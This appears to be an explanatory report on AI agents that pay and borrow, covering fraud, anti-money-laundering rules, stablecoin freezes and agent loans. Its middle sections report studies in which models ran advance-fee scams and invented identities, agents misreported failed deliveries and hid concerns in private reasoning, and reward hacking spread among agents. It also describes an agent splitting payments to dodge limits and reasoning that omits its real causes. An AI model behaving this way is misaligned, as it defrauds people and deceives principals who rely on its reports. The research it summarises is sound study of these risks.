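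Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames employees' "vibe coding" (writing software by giving instructions to an AI model). *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and manipulate people.

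Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the only new element was the hackers' use of Binance's internal AI tool to help reach the two extra computers. He said none of the other steps required an AI model.

Segal's view fits the published timeline best. The AI coding tool in June was bait, and a fake installer for any popular program could have served the same purpose. The hackers may well have used AI themselves, but a belief about their general habits doesn't show that AI changed the outcome. The internal AI tool did help them move through the company, but according to Binance, the first transfers went out through stolen credentials and the signing service. The theft is therefore weak evidence about agents that make payments, but a good example of the danger of giving any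 internal tool too much access.

That problem also occurs at firms nobody has attacked. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carried out identity checks for a consumer credit product. The agents ran on service accounts (logins for software) that had far more permissions than any single task required. The company's access reviews found permissions that no job role justified.

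An attacker who takes over such an agent gets all its permissions. The design firm can limit the damage by giving its purchasing agent no access to employees' computers. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. This would protect the firm's real computers even if an employee fell for a fake job offer.

### People who use agents to defraud

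Scams that take a small sum from each victim used to need a lot of human labour, because somebody had to talk to every victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested whether AI models would do this work. Squire asked ten models to play a seller who gives away furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution.

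The simulated buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per successful payment, compared with a fee of $35 or $70. Real people might pay less often, because Squire instructed every simulated buyer to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. The 2.5 cents excludes the cost of finding victims and opening accounts to receive their money.

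Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which removed the scam without ending the conversation. Kimi K3 collected money in 99 of its 120 conversations. A refusal by one company's model therefore offers limited protection, because a fraudster can switch to another.

The account that receives the money is harder to replace, because identity checks make it difficult for a swindler to open many accounts. The bank that holds the account can also notice when dozens of strangers each send $70 to a new customer. Such payments may also be the first sign of money laundering. A victim's own bank sees much less, since each customer makes one small payment willingly.

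Official statistics tell us more about the use of AI to defraud people than about fraud involving agents that make payments. RUSI cites the 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting service, which recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud. These reports could involve cloned voices, fake photographs or convincing messages.

The percentage doesn't show how common these frauds are, because a rise from 100 reports to 470 and a rise from 10,000 to 47,000 are both increases of 370%. It also measures growth in reports, not in money lost. A fraud is counted only if somebody recognises that AI was involved, so growing awareness could raise the figure even if criminals' behaviour stayed the same. The count also misses the many victims who never realise that AI wrote the messages they received.

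### Agents that deceive on their own

The models in Squire's experiment also told lies that nobody had requested. The most cautious buyers wanted some proof of who the seller was, but the instructions gave the seller no personal name or phone number, so some models made them up. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with these buyers, and the buyer paid every time. DeepSeek described its number as "fabricated but consistent" in its recorded reasoning. These results show that a model told to get a payment may invent whatever the other side asks for. They don't show how often agents lie when their task is honest, because this task was already effectively a scam.

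An agent can also leave its own principal misinformed. Chen and colleagues found that in some failed tasks, the agent had reported a failed delivery as received. In 164 of the *ScamWorld* runs in which the model was deceived, it raised a concern in its private reasoning but never in its messages. Neither finding proves that the agent intended to deceive. But a firm that reads only its agent's messages could miss these problems, so it should also check the agent's reports against receipts and deliveries.

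Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

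Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Something similar could happen in finance. Suppose one of the design firm's agents wants a $900 licence and splits the cost into two $450 payments to stay under the $500 limit. If the payment system approves both, other agents that read the log may learn to split payments too. Companies already keep shared records of approved payments, much like the record in Vaid's experiments.

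But Vaid tested only programming tasks, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also faced a test that honest work could not pass, whereas most honest purchases go through. The effect did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

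Cheating could therefore plausibly spread among payment agents, but this is untested. It seems most likely to spread where agents share a log and a badly designed rule blocks legitimate purchases. The firm could give its agents an approved way to request a $900 licence, and have its payment software apply the limit to total purchases from each seller. Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help.

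## Money-laundering controls once an agent transacts

A bank identifies its customer when the account opens, but usually learns of a crime from what the customer does later. If a swindler's agent collects $70 from each of a hundred strangers, the bank is most likely to notice through the controls it applies after the account opens: monitoring payments, reporting suspicious ones, checking sanctions lists and keeping records of transfers. Most of these duties fall on firms that handle other people's money. The design firm spends its own money, so of these rules only sanctions law binds it directly.

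### What triggers a report or a record

The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a US bank to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN on a suspicious transaction that "involves or aggregates" at least $5,000. The bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transaction was designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US anti-money-laundering law), or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for "the particular customer", with no reasonable explanation that the bank can find. For money services businesses, which include crypto exchanges, the eCFR sets the minimum at $2,000 and counts patterns of transactions.

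An agent paying one cent per database query would need to make 500,000 payments to reach $5,000. No single payment would look worth reporting, so the bank has to recognise that the payments are related.

The bank has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. If the laundering is ongoing, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately. That duty suits agents much better than the filing deadline, because an agent that pays once a second makes about 2.6 million payments in 30 days. The bank may not tell anyone involved that it has filed a report, so it must stop any customer-service AI that can read case files from mentioning one.

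For transfers of $3,000 or more, eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* requires the sender's bank to keep a record of the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, the recipient's bank and any payment instructions that came with the order. A signed mandate attached to the order would arguably count as one of those instructions. If the sender is not an established customer and orders the transfer remotely, the bank must also record "the person placing the payment order", a phrase that does not fit an agent. These rules do not cover card payments.

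The "travel rule" requires firms to pass details of the sender and recipient along with the money. In the US it applies to transfers of $3,000 or more by banks and nonbanks, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the council of US bank supervisors. The UK and EU rules apply to much smaller transfers.

| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
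|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | From $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money services businesses | No minimum | No minimum |
| Details sent with a bank transfer | From $3,000 | Every transfer, with more details above about €1,000 if the money goes abroad | Every transfer, with more details above €1,000 if the money leaves the EU |
| Details sent with a crypto transfer between two firms | From $3,000 | Every transfer, with more details from about €1,000 if it crosses the border | Every transfer, in full |
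| Sanctions | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |

The design firm's $480 font purchase is below every US figure in the table. If one European crypto firm sent the same payment to another, it would have to include the design firm's details.

Sanctions law is the strictest of these rules. A US company that pays a sanctioned person can face a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was paying, and the UK has taken the same approach since 2022. EU sanctions rules protect a payer who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that the payment would break them. An agent that pays through x402 receives an address and a price, but not necessarily the payee's name. The US Treasury publishes some crypto addresses that belong to sanctioned people, and a wallet's code can block payments to those, but it cannot recognise a sanctioned person's unlisted address.

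### Defining normal behaviour

The bank's customer is still the design firm, so the bank monitors the agent's purchases as the firm's behaviour. The firm might have bought a dozen items a month during office hours before it had the agent, but it may now buy hundreds, many at night. On the first day, the bank has no history to use in judging whether this is normal.

The mandate could partly replace that history. If the bank knows that the agent may buy fonts and images for up to $500 each, a transfer to a currency dealer stands out. This works less well for an agent with a broad task, such as "run our marketing", because almost any payee could fit.

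Thousands of a bank's customers may rely on the same AI model, which gives the bank a large group for comparison. But if the AI company updates the model, all of those customers may start to behave differently on the same day, and a detector that looks for sudden changes would flag many honest firms at once.

The recipient may be an agent too. Gong describes a chain in which one agent buys market data from a second, pays a third for analysis and stores its records with a fourth. Some warning signs become less useful in such a market. Money that returns to its starting point would normally worry a bank, but more than half the value that Ling and colleagues traced on Base returned this way, and much of that may come from testing or attempts to fake popularity.

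Some payments never appear on the blockchain individually. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, which lets an agent lock up money at the start of a session and then pay with signed vouchers. The parties exchange the vouchers privately, so an outside observer may see only the opening deposit and the final settlement. This makes small payments cheap, but the service provider holds the payment details that a monitoring firm would want.

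### The alert arithmetic

Suppose a bank monitors 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are illicit. Its detector catches 90% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. That produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 112 is correct.

The bank's staff would need about 1,680 hours to check the alerts at ten minutes each, roughly a year's work for one person. Ling and colleagues' count for Base works out to about 490,000 payments a day, so a firm monitoring similar traffic would get enough alerts every two days to occupy one person for a year.

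The detector's error rate on honest payments is small, but illicit payments are so rare that false alerts still far outnumber correct ones. For half the alerts to be right, the bank could flag no more than about one honest payment in 11,000.

Verifying agents' identities could reduce the false alerts. Suppose verified agents make 800,000 of the payments, and knowing their tasks lets the bank cut its false-alert rate for them from 1% to 0.1%. The total falls to 2,889 alerts, of which 3.1% flag illicit payments. But criminals can get their agents verified too. If 40 of the illicit payments come from verified agents, and the bank trusts those agents so much that it catches only half of these payments, it misses 26 illicit payments in total instead of 10.

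The bank could instead group payments by principal. Suppose 10,000 principals make 100 payments each, and only ten of them make illicit payments, ten each. If the detector has the same error rates for principals as for payments, it flags nine of the ten criminals and about 100 honest principals.

| Method | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Illicit payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment on its own | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 |
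| Verified agents, with the same catch rate | 2,889 | 90 | 3.1% | 10 |
| Verified agents, with half of their illicit payments caught | 2,873 | 74 | 2.6% | 26 |
| Payments grouped by principal | 109 | 9 | 8.3% | 10 |

Reviewing a principal takes longer than reviewing one payment, but even at an hour each, 109 reviews take 109 hours, far less than 1,680. The error rates are assumptions, and a detector might do better or worse with a whole history than with one payment. The bank also has to know which agents belong to which principal, so the method depends on verified identity. If a principal's agents use five providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern, and combining the parts would require the providers to share customers' data.

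The bank could also have an AI model check the alerts a second time. If that check dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 586 of the original 10,089 would remain, and roughly 15% of those would be correct. That is optimistic, because both checks may fail on the same payments. US bank supervisors have also said little about how to test such a system. Guda and colleagues point out that their model-risk guidance, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving".

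Another way to cut the workload is to look at fewer payments. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a general reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. The consultancy K2 Integrity links the proposal to the Treasury Secretary's aim to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks". One-cent payments are an obvious candidate for lower priority. A bank that didn't check them individually should still monitor their total, since FinCEN's rules also apply to aggregate amounts.

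### Whose purpose counts when software splits a payment

Structuring means arranging transactions so as to avoid a report or record that the law requires. In the US it is a crime even if the money is entirely honest. The rule, in an edition from GPO (2013), the government's publishing office, begins "No person shall for the purpose of evading". Under the definition that the FFIEC manual quotes, the offence has these elements:

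- A person acts alone, with others or on behalf of others.
- That person carries out, or tries to carry out, a transaction in currency. One is enough, whatever the amount, and several can be spread across different institutions or days.
- The purpose is to evade the reporting requirements.

"Currency" means notes and coins, because the main report concerned is the one banks file for cash transactions above $10,000. An agent rarely handles cash, but the FFIEC notes that Congress later extended the ban on splitting transactions to cover evasion of record-keeping requirements, including the $3,000 rule for funds transfers. Splitting an electronic transfer to avoid that rule can therefore also be an offence.

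Purpose is the difficult element for agents. If the owner of the design firm tells her agent to split a transfer so that the bank keeps no record, the purpose is hers and the agent is her tool. If the agent splits a payment because a seller bills in instalments, nobody has the forbidden purpose. Nobody has it either when an agent splits a $900 licence fee into two $450 payments to get round the firm's own $500 limit, so the split breaks the firm's rule without breaking the banking rule.

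Suppose the agent has read about the $3,000 threshold and splits a transfer on its own initiative to avoid paperwork. Its log may contain a sentence that looks like proof of purpose. But the agent is not a "person", and nobody at the firm wanted or knew about the split, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone committed the offence.

If an employee learns the agent's purpose from the log and lets it continue, that purpose starts to look like the firm's own. Refusing to read the log may not protect her, since US courts treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

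US law also attributes employees' knowledge to their company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unfiled cash reports, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Extending that approach to a program's records would be a large step, and purpose is harder to establish this way than knowledge.

The bank's reporting duty is easier to apply than the criminal offence. A bank needs only reason to suspect that a transaction was designed to evade the rules, and it does not have to decide who intended the evasion. It may therefore have to report a split transaction even if no court could convict anyone for it.

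Where a duty under UK or EU rules starts at a certain amount, firms must generally add together payments that appear to be linked, whatever the payer's reason for dividing them. This suits agents better than a test of purpose, because a bank can check whether payments have the same payer and payee and fall within a short period. Purpose or knowledge still matters for the crime of money laundering itself. In the UK, a person must know or suspect that the property came from crime.

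### Payments between self-custodial wallets

When the design firm's agent pays the font seller from one self-custodial wallet to another, no bank or exchange handles the payment, so nobody in the transaction has a duty to monitor it, report it or send details with it. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility and the ability to transfer funds without identification among crypto's features.

The firm's exchange knows that the firm withdrew $5,000 to a certain address. If the seller later deposits its earnings at another exchange, that exchange knows who the seller is and can trace the coins back across the public ledger to the firm's wallet. But it sees only an address there, and the travel rule does not require the first exchange to send it the firm's name, because no transfer passed directly between the two exchanges. An investigator with legal powers over both exchanges can combine their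 records to link the firm to the seller.

The stablecoin issuer has more direct power. The smart contract behind a major stablecoin checks each transfer against a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the coins there cannot move, even though the holder still has the key. Tether, the largest issuer, says it has frozen billions of dollars' worth of its coins.

A freeze applies to an address, not to an agent or its owner, and it works only if it comes before the money leaves. After the October theft from Binance, platforms froze about 45% of the money, but that theft was large enough to attract immediate attention. An agent that moves small sums would attract much less attention. An issuer can also freeze an honest firm's wallet by mistake, which leaves the firm unable to use its money.

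In the US, the GENIUS Act will require licensed issuers to be able to obey lawful orders to freeze coins. The Act dates from July 2025 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) and takes effect on 18 January 2027. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a joint proposal by FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, would add detail by treating issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and requiring sanctions programmes. Issuers would have to maintain the technical ability to block, freeze and reject impermissible transactions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

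These duties would cover a coin even after the issuer sells it, including when other people transfer it among themselves on the secondary market, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that identity checks would still cover only an issuer's direct customers. An issuer could therefore freeze the design firm's wallet without knowing whose it was.

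The detailed money-laundering rules will apply later than the Act. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) describes a rule on reserves, redemption and supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. That rule takes effect on the same day as the Act but leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules. The FinCEN and OFAC proposal would give issuers 12 months to comply after the final version is published, according to Mondaq (2026). With comments open until June 2026, issuers would have to comply in mid-2027 at the earliest.

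In October 2026 the US regulator FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal for record-keeping, identity verification and reporting on certain transactions between exchanges and self-custodial (private) wallets. It also withdrew a proposal aimed at mixers, services that pool coins from many people to hide who paid whom. FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda and the comments it had received.

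### A travel rule for agents

Gong lists the information a market needs once agents can pay, including who authorised the action, what mandate limited it and which counterparty the agent chose. An agent travel rule would require each payment to carry some of this information along with the names of the sender and recipient. The font seller's bank could then see that software had sent the $480, who it was acting for and what limit applied. The bank could then group payments by principal, as in the alert example.

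A simpler extension failed in the US, which suggests that this one would be hard to pass there. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for keeping records of cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, and FinCEN proposed the same cut for the travel rule. They withdrew both plans in November 2026. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned of costs for small institutions and said that people sending money home might switch to services with less oversight. Others wanted a threshold above $3,000 because that figure dates from 1995.

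Coin Center objected that a $250 threshold would put ordinary people's payments under surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously considered the harm to privacy, according to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. FinCEN had argued that criminals increasingly used small transfers.

Both objections are stronger for agents. Processing a name, an address and a mandate could easily cost more than a one-cent payment is worth, and the mandate may reveal what the payer is working on. Yet nearly all such payments would fall below even a $250 threshold. A threshold based on the running total between two parties would be cheaper. If it were set at $1,000, the design firm's details would go to the font seller's bank once, with the third $480 payment. Somebody would have to track that total, though, and a rule that binds only financial firms would still miss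 payments between self-custodial wallets.

### Logs of an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. A log of that text could help a bank decide whether an odd payment has an innocent explanation, or help a court decide why an agent split a transfer. The log may also contain warnings that the agent never put in its messages, as in some *ScamWorld* runs.

The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, although an agent that buys fonts is probably not high-risk. These records are useful only if someone can connect them to a particular decision. Guda and colleagues deployed agents for identity checks and logged every tool the agents used, but could not trace the logs to the corresponding cases. They also found that the agents had been applying an outdated policy and demanding checks that some customers no longer needed.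 They responded by recording the messages between agents under a single case number, along with the version of each policy.

At about 2,000 words of reasoning per payment, the 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues counted would produce around 1.6 terabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive. Reading the text would cost more than storing it, because the 10,089 alerts in the example would come with 20 million words.

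Privacy is a harder problem because an agent's reasoning may include details about clients, unreleased projects or a traveller's health, none of which the bank needs. The firm also may not have the full text, since some AI companies give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning may also be wrong about why it acted. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a plausible explanation is still weak evidence that a payment was innocent. An incriminating passage is more useful as a reason to investigate, though it does not show what the firm's owner knew.

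For most alerts, a bank would learn more from the mandate, the seller's receipt and the payment than from the agent's reasoning log. It can check those three against each other and against other companies' records. The firm should keep the reasoning log, and the bank should request it when those records conflict. This also limits how much of the firm's business the bank can read.

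## Who owes the debt when an agent borrows

When an agent spends its owner's money, the owner can lose only the funds the agent can access. When the agent borrows, it creates a debt that it cannot itself owe. The lender therefore needs a person or company to hold liable, and a legal basis for making that party repay a loan it may never have seen.

### The Bank of Bots loan

In April 2026 Bank of Bots, a US company that offers credit to AI agents, announced what it called the world's first loan issued to and managed by an agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent's human operator passed the KYC checks. The agent then applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key, and received USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in a self-custodial wallet. It was meant to spend the money and manage repayment by itself.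 The chief executive, Adam Wininger, said a machine now had "its own credit line".

Neither the announcement nor The Paypers' coverage of the launch gives the loan's amount, interest rate or repayment date, or names the debtor. *Bankofbots*, Bank of Bots' manual for agents, explains the product but not this loan. None of these sources says whether the agent repaid it.

Under the manual, an agent requests a loan by stating the amount, the number of days, and the purpose. An administrator funds the request, the agent signs the terms, and the USDC moves automatically to the agent's wallet. An agent can have up to five active loans, and a default blocks new borrowing for 90 days.

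The agent may have had less independence than the announcement suggests. The administrator acts before the agent signs, so a person at the lender could have approved the April loan even if no human took part in the signing. According to the announcement, the money went into a Safe, a type of wallet that can require several signatures. In the manual's standard setup, the agent, the operator and Bank of Bots each hold one key, and any two of them can move the money. The agent then cannot spend a loan alone, and the operator and the lender could together take the money back. But the manual describes loans as going to the agent's own wallet, so it is unclear which arrangement applied in April.

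The operator is the most likely debtor. The manual mentions a capped "operator facility", and in banking a facility is an agreement to lend up to a certain amount. If the operator signed one, the agent was drawing on the operator's credit, much as an employee does with a company card. FF News also reports that the lender relied only "partially" on the agent's payment record, so the operator's finances may have counted too. If the only signed document names the agent, the lender would have to prove that the operator authorised the loan. The KYC check would not be enough, because it verifies the operator's identity without committing the operator to repay.

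### How a program can commit its owner

The state laws that can bind a shopper to her agent's purchase follow the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that is about 25 years old. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* by the law firm Proskauer. Minnesota's version of UETA's section 14, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, also covers contracts between the "electronic agents" of two parties. A recent example may be the contract described in Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*, in which two agents reportedly chose to trade a logo.

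Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, contains a similar rule, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010). A contract does not fail solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A borrower therefore cannot escape a loan just because a machine agreed to it, but other law decides when the machine's act counts as the borrower's.

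The agent's signature raises the same problem. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, a person must make or adopt an electronic signature with the intent to sign. Software is not a person, so its key can produce a legal signature only for somebody who meant it to. UETA's drafters reasoned that this intention comes from how people program and use the machine. This reasoning is easy to accept when an owner deliberately turns on a borrowing feature, but harder when an owner installs Bank of Bots' software only to build a payment record, because the software's manual tells agents that loan operations are "normal agent actions". ClawHub's *Bankofbots*, an automated security review of the software, warns that this could lead to accidental borrowing.

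Courts have generally treated a program as a tool of whoever uses it. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer mistakenly reinstated a lapsed policy, and a US appeals court held the insurer to it. Singapore's highest court took a similar approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. It upheld the trades, partly because the programmer who set the price had not known anyone would trade on it by mistake.

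Taken strictly, this view would make the owner liable for every loan the software takes out. But both cases involved programs that followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can choose to borrow when nobody planned for it to. Courts could instead adapt the rules for human agents, under which a principal is liable only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. These rules seem fairer for loans, because a lender can ask for proof of authority before it pays out. But they would apply only by analogy, since a legal "agent" has to be a person.

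### Three loans to the design firm

**The firm allowed borrowing.** Suppose the design firm gives its agent a mandate to draw on the $2,000 credit line and sends the lender a copy. If the agent draws $480 for a font, the firm owes $480 plus interest, even if the font is useless. If the firm told the agent never to borrow for fonts but didn't tell the lender, the firm probably still owes the money, because the mandate it sent made the agent appear to have permission. The firm has a better defence if a thief copies the agent's key and borrows with it, since neither the firm nor its software took out that loan. The credit agreement may still put the risk of a stolen key on the firm.

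**The firm allowed spending only.** Suppose the mandate covers purchases, and the agent borrows $2,000 from a lender the firm has never heard of. The agent had no actual authority to borrow. Courts have long been reluctant to read a power to buy as including a power to borrow. In the English case *Jacobs v. Morris* (1902), a man with a power of attorney to buy goods borrowed money in his principal's name and misused it. The lender had not read the power of attorney, and the principal did not have to repay.

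The lender might argue that the agent appeared to have authority to borrow, but the lender would need evidence of something the firm did, such as registering the agent with the lender or repaying an earlier loan. The agent's own statement that it may borrow is not enough. A purchase mandate would weaken the lender's case, because a lender that checked the mandate would have seen that it didn't mention borrowing.

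Even if the firm never authorised the loan, it cannot keep the money. If the agent has spent $480 on a font the firm needed, the firm must return the other $1,520 and may have to pay for the benefit it got from the font. It would not owe the agreed interest. But if an employee finds out about the loan and lets the agent keep spending it, a court could decide that the firm has accepted the whole agreement.

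**Nobody can identify a principal.** An agent could also apply from a wallet that no provider has linked to a person. If the lender pays out without an identity check and later finds someone who authorised the borrowing, that person owes the debt, even if the lender didn't know about them when it made the loan. If it finds nobody, it has no one to sue. A court can usually hold a human personally liable for signing on behalf of a non-existent principal, but it can't hold software liable. The lender can then recover only what its contract or code lets it take, such as collateral.

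### What lenders must tell and check

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Its Regulation B defines an "applicant" as a person who requests or receives credit or may become liable for it, so the applicant is the student or design firm behind the agent. A lender may not refuse them on grounds such as race or sex, but the Act does not stop the lender from refusing all applications that come from software.

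The table shows the main protections if the student from the laptop example takes out an ordinary unsecured loan to pay for it.

| Protection | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the loan | Annual rate, finance charge and total payments in writing before she commits | Annual rate and total cost before she commits, plus an adequate explanation | A standard form in good time before she commits |
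| Refusal | Notice, normally within 30 days, with specific reasons or the right to ask for them | Notice if the refusal relied on a credit agency's data, with the agency's details | Prompt notice, including whether the assessment was automated |
| Affordability | Required for credit cards and mortgages, with no general federal duty for other loans | The lender must assess whether she can afford to repay | The lender may lend only if she is likely to repay |
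| Withdrawal | No general right for unsecured loans | 14 days | 14 days, or longer if she never received the terms |

The EU column reflects the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many small or interest-free ones that the old directive left out.

These duties limit how far a lender can rely on an agent's own record. Bank of Bots gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000, based partly on its past payments. A UK or EU lender also needs to know about the student's income and other debts, because she is the one who has to repay. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons, such as a short payment history, rather than say only that the applicant's score was too low.

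An agent can also apply to far more lenders than a person would. If the student's agent approaches 50 lenders in a minute and they all refuse, she could receive 50 notices. If she accepts an offer from one of them, the other 49 probably do not have to send a notice, because Regulation B relaxes the duty when somebody applies to several lenders on an applicant's behalf. However, a student who never asked for a loan might first learn from a refusal notice that her agent had been trying to get one.

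The UK's signature rule is probably the hardest for an agent to satisfy. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the borrower's signature but lets someone else sign "on behalf of" the lender, which suggests that an individual borrower must sign personally. If she hasn't, the lender needs a court's permission to enforce the agreement. The court could grant it if the missing signature did her no harm, but a lender that lets agents sign thousands of small loans would not want to go to court over each one.

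### When the borrower is a company

The design firm has fewer protections than the student. US federal rules on cost disclosure and the EU directive cover only consumers. The UK Consumer Credit Act does not cover limited companies, although it usually covers sole traders who borrow £25,000 or less for a business.

Regulation B does cover business credit. If the firm's annual revenue is $1 million or less, a US lender must normally tell it about a refusal within 30 days. Some states also require cost disclosures for small business loans. In California, a non-bank lender must generally disclose the cost of financing up to $500,000 and get the borrower's signature on the disclosure before completing the deal. The design firm's agent could probably sign the disclosure under UETA if the firm had authorised it to borrow.

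An owner can still be personally liable for a company's debt. Wells Fargo's agreement for its BusinessLine credit line treats a transfer request by anyone the business has authorised as evidence that the business accepts the terms. It also makes the guarantor, an individual who signs for the business, personally liable for the entire debt. An owner who signed such a guarantee years ago could therefore owe money that her company's agent draws today, if the bank can show that the company authorised the agent.

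### Disclosures that only an agent reads

If a lender sends loan terms to a company's agent, which reads and accepts them without showing them to a human, the lender has probably done enough to notify the company. Under UETA, an electronic record is received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such records and can retrieve them from, even if no individual knows it has arrived. The company chose to let software handle its correspondence, so it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that no human read the terms.

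A lender has to be more careful with a consumer. E-SIGN requires her to consent to electronic disclosures in a way that reasonably shows she can open them. If her agent downloads a file, that shows only that the agent can open it. PolicyRisk summarises the Act's definition of a consumer as including her legal representative, but that most naturally means someone like a guardian. If the student had already given valid consent and the lender emailed her the terms, the disclosure would probably count even if only her agent opened the email, because the law requires the lender to make the terms accessible to her but does not require her to read them.

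Under E-SIGN, a loan contract is not automatically invalid because the lender skipped the consent step and the consumer never confirmed her consent electronically. But the lender may have failed to make the disclosure in writing, as the lending rules require, and could owe her damages for that.

European law places more weight on getting the customer's attention. In *BAWAG* (2017), a case about payment services, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank does not "provide" information merely by leaving it in a customer's online-banking mailbox. The bank must also alert her, for example with an email to an address she uses. By the same reasoning, a lender that left terms in an agent's inbox would not have provided them to the student unless it also contacted her.

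The new EU directive partly deals with fast decisions. If the lender provides the loan information less than a day before the consumer commits, it must remind her, between one and seven days after the agreement, that she has a right to withdraw. An agent that borrows within seconds would always trigger this reminder. If she never receives the contract terms, the withdrawal period can last a year and 14 days, or have no end if nobody told her she could withdraw. If she withdraws, she must repay what she borrowed and the interest so far, so withdrawing does not help much if the agent has already wasted the money.

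A lender can avoid most of this uncertainty by contacting the student directly, which costs almost nothing because the lender already has her details from the identity check. It should use an address that the agent cannot read or delete from, since an attacker who controls the agent could hide the message.

### When the agent's supplier becomes a credit broker

An AI company whose assistant finds loans for other people may well be a credit broker, but the design firm is not one when its own agent looks for a loan for the firm. In the UK, credit broking includes introducing an individual to a lender, presenting a loan agreement to them or helping them prepare one. A company that does any of this as a business generally needs a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator's November guidance also covers agents that arrange borrowing.

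Suppose the student asks a shopping assistant to find a £400 laptop. If the assistant only reports that the shop accepts instalments, it has described the shop's terms. But if it picks a lender, fills in the application and earns the AI company an £8 commission, the company looks like a broker. Under UK rules that began in July 2026, most shops do not need a broker's licence to offer another company's instalment loans at the checkout. The AI company is not the shop, so it cannot assume this exemption covers it.

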